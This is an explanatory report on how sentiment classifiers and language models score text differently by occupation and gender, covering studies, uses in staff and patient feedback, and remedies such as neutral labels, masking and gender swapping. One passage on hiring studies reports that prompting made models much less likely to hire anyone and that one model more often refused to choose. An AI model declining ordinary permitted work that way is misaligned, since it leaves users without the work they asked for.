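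The neutral score is the best of the three standards for a tool presented as measuring the writer's attitude. Public opinion suits a tool that measures how highly people regard a job. Real conditions are more useful for explaining scores than for judging them.

### Judging people who use base rates

Most pilots are men. This is a base rate, the frequency of something in a group, and it is relevant to guessing whether an unknown person is a pilot. It doesn't help in scoring "This woman is a pilot", which already states her job, though some people would use it to defend a gap between the scores for female and male pilots.

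People's views about such guesses can be inconsistent. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji gave two chatbots a task that 348 people had done for a study published in 2019. In the first of the task's two parts, the participant is told that a man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and estimates the probability that the man is the pilot. The participant then learns that one of them has talked to air traffic control, and estimates again.

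After some unrelated questions, the participant gets a different scene, in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery. Someone called Person X says the man is more likely to be a doctor. The participant rates this statement from 1 to 7 on how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it is.

People used gender base rates in their own estimates, then gave Person X median ratings of 3 to 4 for doing the same, slightly but significantly below the midpoint overall. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models condemned reasoning they had just used.

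For the models, the doctor scene can't support that charge. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how much more often doctors perform surgery than nurses do. Suppose the starting probability of being a doctor is 0.7 for the man and 0.3 for the woman. If doctors perform surgery ten times as often as nurses, learning that both people have performed surgery raises the probabilities to 0.96 and 0.81, and Person X is right. But in a separate experiment, the models' answer in at least 99 per cent of trials was that nurses never perform surgery. If that were true, the ratio would be infinite, and anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be a doctor. The man and the woman would then be equally likely to be doctors and Person X would be wrong, so a low accuracy rating is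 consistent with the models' answers about nurses.

The objection is weaker for the human participants, some of whom thought that nurses sometimes perform surgery. It is also weaker for a pilot study in which Person X made the same kind of claim about a man and a woman who had both carved a pig. People who are not butchers can carve a pig, so the base rate still matters. Both models condemned Person X there too, but they had not first made their own estimates about butchers, so their answers do not show inconsistency. People judged Person X more leniently over butchers than over doctors, and did not significantly condemn Person X over construction workers.

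Another explanation is that people take Person X's remark as a sign of prejudice. Vitali and Banaji reply that the same participant had just made a similar judgment. But the airline question forces participants to make a choice about two people knowing only their gender, whereas Person X volunteers a ranking of two people who have done the same thing.

In the human results, people's private estimates follow the labour market, but many people think it unfair to voice such an estimate about an individual. This is a problem for anyone who wants a classifier to agree with the public, because matching the estimates would lead to different scores than matching the moral judgments.

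### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test would begin with about 200 jobs, chosen before anyone sees their scores. For each, researchers would record the female share, survey ratings of gender typing, pay, schooling, and conditions such as danger and hours. They would then match each women's job with a men's job that has similar pay and schooling. Close matches are not always available. Nurses and scientists earn almost the same, but many scientists need longer schooling. Some men's jobs, such as logging, are so dangerous that they have no counterpart among women's jobs. The matched comparison would cover only jobs with a close match. Researchers should also report the unmatched comparison, because matching on pay can hide the devaluation of women's work.

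The sentences should come from real text but fit any job, such as "My neighbour, who is a ..., moved here last year." About 50 would be enough, each tested with every job and with a woman, a man and a person of unstated gender. This would combine natural wording with the control of templates. Human readers should first confirm that the sentences are neutral. A dozen words that are not jobs, such as "visitor", would provide a baseline. The researchers should train some of the classifiers on texts other than film reviews, so that accidents such as the high score for "secretary" aren't mistaken for attitudes.

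Each classifier needs a neutral label and should have learned it from whole sentences. The researchers should analyse probabilities instead of labels, to avoid a mass of ties. One suitable measure is

y = ln(p₊ / p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". It equals z₊ − z₋, so it can reveal a preference even when "neutral" is the most probable label. They should also report p₊ − p₋, which shows whether the preference is large enough to matter. If p₊ is 0.015 and p₋ is 0.005, for example, y is 1.1, but the classifier is 98 per cent sure that the sentence is neutral.

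A multilevel model, another name for the mixed-effects model that Shrestha and colleagues recommend, could then analyse all the sentences with a stated gender together:

y = a + bG + cF + dGF + controls + u(job) + v(wording) + w(classifier) + error

G is ½ for women and −½ for men, and F is the job's female share minus the average share. The terms u, v and w allow for jobs, wordings and classifiers that score unusually high or low. The effect of G should also be allowed to vary by job, wording and classifier, and the effect of F by wording and classifier. *PowerBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing whether language models' refusal rates depend on who makes the request. It treats its 24 models as a sample and lets the effect of the feature under test vary between them.

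The researchers would fit the model with schooling and conditions as controls, first without pay and then with it.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| b differs from zero | The classifier favours one gender whatever the job |
| d is positive | People score higher in jobs that fit their gender, as the ordinary stereotype predicts |
| d is negative | People score lower in jobs that fit their gender, as BERT's gaps for pilots and flight attendants suggested |
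| c is negative without pay and near zero with it | Scores follow pay, which devaluation may have lowered |
| c is negative both times | Women's jobs score lower for some reason other than pay |
| b, c and d are near zero but jobs still differ widely | Scores depend on topics, class or accidents of the training text |

Repeating the analysis with gender typing instead of female share would show whether scores depend on beliefs about a job or on who actually does it. Even if c stayed negative after every adjustment, an unmeasured difference between the jobs could be the cause. Retraining the classifiers on text with the gendered words swapped would test this directly, because the swap changes a job's association with women but not its pay, dangers or usual topics.

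## Does it matter where sentiment scores are used, and can it be reduced?

A low score for "This man is a truck driver" causes harm only when someone uses such scores to compare people, teams or employers. Organisations do make these comparisons, mostly using comments from staff, customers and patients. The effect of a job on the score can distort the comparisons only if the comments mention jobs, and it matters most when the comparison is between different jobs.

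### Who compares scores

Many employers use software to sort answers to open questions in staff surveys. Microsoft's *Use Viva Glint's Comments report* describes a tool that counts positive, negative and neutral comments and lets managers view them by demographic group. Suppose women's comments mention nurses more often and men's mention engineers more often. If the classifier scores "nurse" lower than "engineer", women will look less satisfied than men even if both groups are equally satisfied.

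Workvivo, another staff platform, subtracts the percentage of negative comments from the percentage of positive ones. It labels a result from 21 to 60 "positive" and one from −19 to 20 "neutral", and it shows results for as few as five comments. With only five comments, one error can change the label. Three positive comments, one neutral and one negative give 60 − 20 = 40, which is "positive". If the classifier mislabels the neutral comment as negative because it mentions a low-scoring job, the result is 60 − 40 = 20, which is "neutral".

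Researchers also apply sentiment analysis to employer reviews on sites such as Glassdoor. *Natural Language Processing for Human Resources* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the diversity of job categories an open challenge for this work. Reviews of a hospital mention nurses and reviews of an airline mention pilots, so a model that scores text differently depending on the occupation mentioned could make either the hospital or the airline look like the worse employer.

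Health care has the largest body of research on feedback about staff. *The Use of Natural Language Processing to Interpret Unstructured Patient Feedback* (Feizollah, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies, 32 of which used sentiment analysis. Several found that younger doctors got higher scores. Each of these studies covered a single specialty, such as urology or psychiatry, so the name of the specialty could not have caused the difference. Comparing specialties would be riskier, because scores could be affected by job titles and by the words patients use to describe their conditions. Patients of spine surgeons, for example, can hardly avoid the word "pain", which a classifier may treat as negative even in a grateful review.

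The design of the classifier also matters. Eleven of the studies used VADER, a free tool that adds up ratings from a list of words, so a job title affects the score only if it is on the list. *Development of a patients' satisfaction analysis system* describes a design more exposed to bias, which sorts messages to a hospital into positive and negative and picks out the names of wards and staff. Its training data had 540 negative messages and 282 positive ones, with no neutral category. A classifier that learned only these proportions would give every message a score of 0.34, the share that were positive, so a neutral statement that names a nurse could easily count as a complaint.

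In media research, a job effect would distort rankings of professions more than trends over time. If Baruah and colleagues' classifier had scored every mention of doctors a little too low, doctors would have ranked too low in every decade, but the error would not have made them appear to decline. Doctors' ranking also depends on which genres people watch, since mentions of them were more favourable in action titles and less favourable in horror.

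Sentiment analysis is sometimes also used to screen applications. The review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* cites a study of recommendation letters in which Black applicants received the most positive sentiment and Hispanic applicants the least. All the applicants wanted to train as doctors, so occupation could affect the scores only if the letters mentioned other jobs, for example if one applicant used to be a soldier and another a dancer.

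A job effect could plausibly cause harm, but none of these works measures that harm in a system that people use. Feizollah and colleagues found little evidence that clinics use such methods, although The Health Foundation's *Scale, spread and embed Using natural language processing of free-text patient experience* describes a plan to test one in 20 to 30 trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

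Organisations could look for it with data they already have. Several of the studies of patient feedback found that sentiment scores correlate strongly with the star ratings that patients give. If comments about nurses score lower than comments about pharmacists with the same number of stars, the classifier may be penalising the word "nurse". (Patients might also use the stars differently for different jobs, so this would be a reason to investigate and not yet a proof.)

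### How a small shift changes a complaint rate

Suppose a classifier with two labels scores 100 comments about pilots and 100 about nurses. Each set has 45 favourable comments, 15 critical ones and 40 neutral ones, such as "The nurse came at nine." Any comment that scores below 0.5 counts as a complaint. The neutral comments about pilots have scores spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70, so half count as complaints. The word "nurse" lowers every score by 0.10, so the neutral comments about nurses range from 0.20 to 0.60, and three-quarters count as complaints. The favourable and critical comments score too far from 0.5 for the shift to change whether they count as complaints.

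| | Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, either job | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Pilots, as classified | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Nurses, as classified | 55 | 45 | 10 |

The complaint rate is 45 per cent for nurses and 35 per cent for pilots, although people complained equally often about both. In Workvivo's terms, feeling about pilots would be "positive" and feeling about nurses "neutral". (Workvivo's own classifier has a neutral label, so it is less exposed to this error.)

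The difference between the two jobs is

share of neutral comments × shift / width of the neutral scores = 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.10

If only 4 per cent of comments were neutral, the same shift would change the complaint rate by 1 percentage point. The shift therefore matters less for reviews that people write because they are angry or delighted than for routine survey answers.

A fixed shift also cancels out when a hospital compares its nurses' scores this year with last year's, provided the classifier stays the same. But classifiers sometimes change. In May 2025, Culture Amp, which sells survey software, changed how its tool handles neutral comments, so a difference between a team's scores before and after that date could come from the software.

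### What language models do with job applicants

There is more evidence on hiring, where researchers have asked language models to judge invented or altered applications. These studies show how gender affects decisions by models that employers might use. They can't show that sentiment classifiers treat jobs unfairly, because the models judged candidates rather than the tone of a text.

In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues summarise an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The differences were small. Compared with white men, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. But if an employer advanced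 only candidates who scored at least 80, Black women's chances of advancing would rise by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, while Black men's would fall by 1.4. The preference for women appeared in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, so it looks like a general gender effect rather than an occupational stereotype.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, up to GPT-4, on the same 120 résumés with different names or pronouns. The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less pay. The gap across all industries was under 3 cents in the dollar. A test using only ratings would have missed this pay gap.

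In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview, using 48,048 pairs of male and female profiles for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, invited men more often, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models invited women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. This explanation depends heavily on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which An and colleagues found favoured women when it gave scores instead of answering yes or no.

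Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, also favoured women in one task and men in another. It gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' experiment, but ranked men higher in *FAIRE* (2025), a set of tests that includes ranking candidates. Men's average rank was 1.11 and women's was 1.89, where 1 is the best. A candidate's position can affect the choice too. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini chose the woman 54.8 per cent of the time when it compared a man with a woman, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8 per cent of the time.

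Most recent evidence nevertheless suggests that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which is set in Japan, found that four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave women significantly higher scores. An exception is *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which ranked résumés by how close their vectors were to the vector of a job description. This method, which is more similar to the word vectors inside sentiment classifiers, favoured male names.

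*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) is the clearest test of whether the gender gap depends on the job. The study gave six mid-sized models 332,044 real job advertisements from India and asked each model to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Most models favoured men, but the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma. The choices followed ordinary stereotypes, with men chosen more often in fields such as construction and women more often in fields such as personal care. The forced choice probably exaggerates these differences, because the candidates differ only in gender and the model cannot rate them equally.

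Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's decision threshold so that women received half of the recommendations. Between 21 and 38 per cent of the women would still have had to change occupation to match the men's distribution across jobs. The adjustment removed the average gender gap, but the models still favoured women for some jobs and men for others. Removing the average gender gap from sentiment scores could likewise leave gender differences within individual occupations.

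Gerszberg and colleagues told models to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or asked them to explain their answers. Neither instruction consistently reduced the gender gaps, and asking for explanations made the models 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's test, telling Llama 3.1 to act as a disagreeable person reduced stereotyping, but the model more often refused to choose, and when it did choose, it picked women only 11 per cent of the time.

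### Adding a neutral label

The most direct remedy for a sentiment classifier is a label for neutral text. If the classifier in the example had labelled all 40 neutral comments as neutral, the complaint rate would have been 15 per cent for both jobs.

Real classifiers miss many neutral texts. The best model in Karakaş and Şimşek's test of Turkish reviews recognised 61 per cent of the neutral ones. At that rate, about 16 of the 40 neutral comments would still be labelled positive or negative. If these split as before, the complaint rates would be about 23 per cent for pilots and 27 per cent for nurses. The neutral label would cut the false difference from 10 points to 4.

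The Strategy Unit's *Project outcomes* describes a tool for classifying patient comments. It uses DistilBERT, the same kind of model as Hugging Face's film-review classifier, but has a neutral label. Most of the effort in building such a tool goes into labelling. Baruah and colleagues had two people label each of 15,000 mentions of professions and kept only the 9,613 on which both agreed. Discarding the rest gives cleaner training data but probably also removes many of the borderline cases that a classifier most needs to learn.

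A classifier also needs testing in each setting where people use it. *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback* (2025) reports that an algorithm for NHS comments, developed using comments from hospital inpatients, was less accurate in some care settings because patients there used different words. Further coding and testing improved the algorithm.

### Masking job titles

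Another remedy is to replace every job title with the same word, such as "worker", before scoring. "The nurse came at nine" and "The pilot came at nine" then become the same sentence and get the same score.

The software first has to find the job titles, which is hard because some have other meanings. "Cobbler", for example, can mean a shoemaker or a dessert. In a check of 200 possible job mentions, 94 per cent of those that Baruah and colleagues' program accepted were real, but it found only 78 per cent of the real ones. Masking with that program would leave about a fifth of the titles in place.

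Other words can also reveal someone's job. A person who "changed my dressing" is probably a nurse. Anonymous job applications have a similar weakness, since employers may infer an applicant's gender from the wording, as *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* points out. Masking can also destroy the meaning of a complaint, turning "I asked for a doctor and got a receptionist" into "I asked for a worker and got a worker."

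The extreme version of masking is a classifier that uses only opinion words. Huang and colleagues used one as a check on GPT-2's stories about different jobs. It classified 69.6 per cent of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 92.7 per cent for BERT. Masking only the job titles should reduce accuracy far less, because the classifier could still use the rest of the sentence.

One could also keep the sentence natural by scoring it with many different titles and taking the average:

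masked score(x) = (1/J) × the sum over jobs j of f(x with job j)

J is the number of jobs and f is the classifier's ordinary score. The nurse and pilot versions of a sentence get the same result because both use the same list of jobs. With 20 jobs, scoring takes 20 times as much computation, and some versions will be odd, such as one in which a pilot changes a dressing.

### Swapping genders in the training data

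Developers can add a copy of each training text with the genders swapped and the label unchanged. If "She is wonderful in this film" is labeled positive, "He is wonderful in this film" is added as positive too. In 2018 work cited by Huang and colleagues, Lu and others proposed this method for reducing occupational gender bias and found that it preserved a model's performance much better than altering the word vectors did.

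In SST-2, 53.5 per cent of the sentences with a male noun are positive, compared with 59.9 per cent of those with a female noun. After swapping, each group contains a version of every sentence, excluding those that mention both genders. Both shares become 55.6 per cent, so the labels no longer train the classifier to favour either gender.

Swapping does not change the link between job titles and sentiment. If 8 of the 10 training texts with the word "secretary" are positive, then 16 of 20 are positive once the swapped copies are added, and the classifier can still learn to score secretaries highly. In terms of the earlier equation, swapping removes the gender effect and the interaction from the labels but leaves the job effect, so it would not stop truck drivers from scoring below scientists.

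Swapping gendered words may not fully remove the gender effect from BERT either. Pretraining may already have left BERT with a negative association with "spinster", and balanced film reviews don't necessarily remove it. The method also depends on which words are swapped. Jentzsch and Turan's results changed direction with the choice of word list, so a developer who swapped only pronouns could leave a gap between "actor" and "actress".

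### Training a model to write alike about different jobs

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the job effect itself, in models that generate text. They took two language models, one trained on news and one on Wikipedia, and continued training them with an extra penalty:

loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness loss

The prediction loss is the usual error in predicting the next word, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. To compute the penalty, the method takes a training text up to a job title, makes a second version with a different job, and compares what happens inside the model. The two methods make this comparison differently:

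embedding method: fairness loss = 1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))

sentiment method: fairness loss = 1 − cos(s(h(x)), s(h(x′)))

Here x and x′ are the two versions, and h is the model's internal activations, averaged over its last two layers in the embedding method. The cosine (cos) is 1, and the penalty is zero, when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The embedding method pushes the model to treat the two jobs alike in every respect. The sentiment method first passes the activations through s, a small network trained to recognise sentiment, so the model can still distinguish the jobs in other ways.

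Both methods made the sentiment of the generated texts more similar across jobs. In a test with human raters, the sentiment method reduced the distance between continuations about designers and accountants from 0.333 to 0.056. That is about as low as the test can go, because with only 50 continuations per job, two batches about the same job would typically differ by about 0.06 if ratings were spread evenly over the scale.

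The texts also became less relevant to the job. These are the results for occupations in the news model. The "relevant" column gives the share of continuations that scored close enough in meaning to the opening on an automatic measure.

| Version | Perplexity | Relevant | Mentions the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding method, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding method, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
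| Sentiment method, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment method, λ = 1000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

The fairness penalty hardly changed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but it cut relevance by half or more at the strongest settings in the table. A developer who checked only perplexity would miss this loss. With the embedding method at λ = 1000, the model wrote almost the same text about a sheriff as about a designer, and neither text had much to do with the job. At similar levels of fairness, the sentiment method kept the text more relevant.

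The extra training took only 3 to 15 hours, but it requires access to the model's weights, so an employer who rents a commercial chatbot can't do it. The method also relies on s to separate sentiment from everything else. Huang and colleagues trained s on labels from Google's sentiment service, so any job effect in that service could carry over to s. They left out neutral examples because s worked better without them.

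A developer could adapt the idea to a sentiment classifier by penalising differences in z₊ − z₋ between versions of a sentence that name different jobs. This would target the job effect directly, which gender swapping can't do.

### Receptionists and the word "rude"

Organisations sometimes need to know how real comments about different jobs differ. *Web-Based Textual Analysis of Free-Text Patient Experience Comments From a Survey* found that patients of general practices used "rude" most often about reception staff. If a practice tried to address bias by adjusting its scores until every job had the same average, receptionists would look no worse than nurses, and the practice would lose useful information from its survey.

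Masking the title avoids this as long as the practice keeps a separate record of which job each comment concerns. "The receptionist was rude" becomes "The worker was rude", which still gets a low score. Where masking is impractical, the practice could estimate the job effect from neutral sentences and subtract only that:

corrected(x) = z(x) − (n(j) − n)

Here z(x) is the comment's value of z₊ − z₋, n(j) is the average value for neutral sentences about job j, and n is the average of n(j) over all jobs. Suppose comments about receptionists average 0.8 lower than comments about nurses, and neutral sentences about receptionists average 0.3 lower than those about nurses. The correction removes 0.3 and leaves a difference of 0.5 that comes from what patients wrote. The neutral sentences would need many different wordings to give a reliable n(j).
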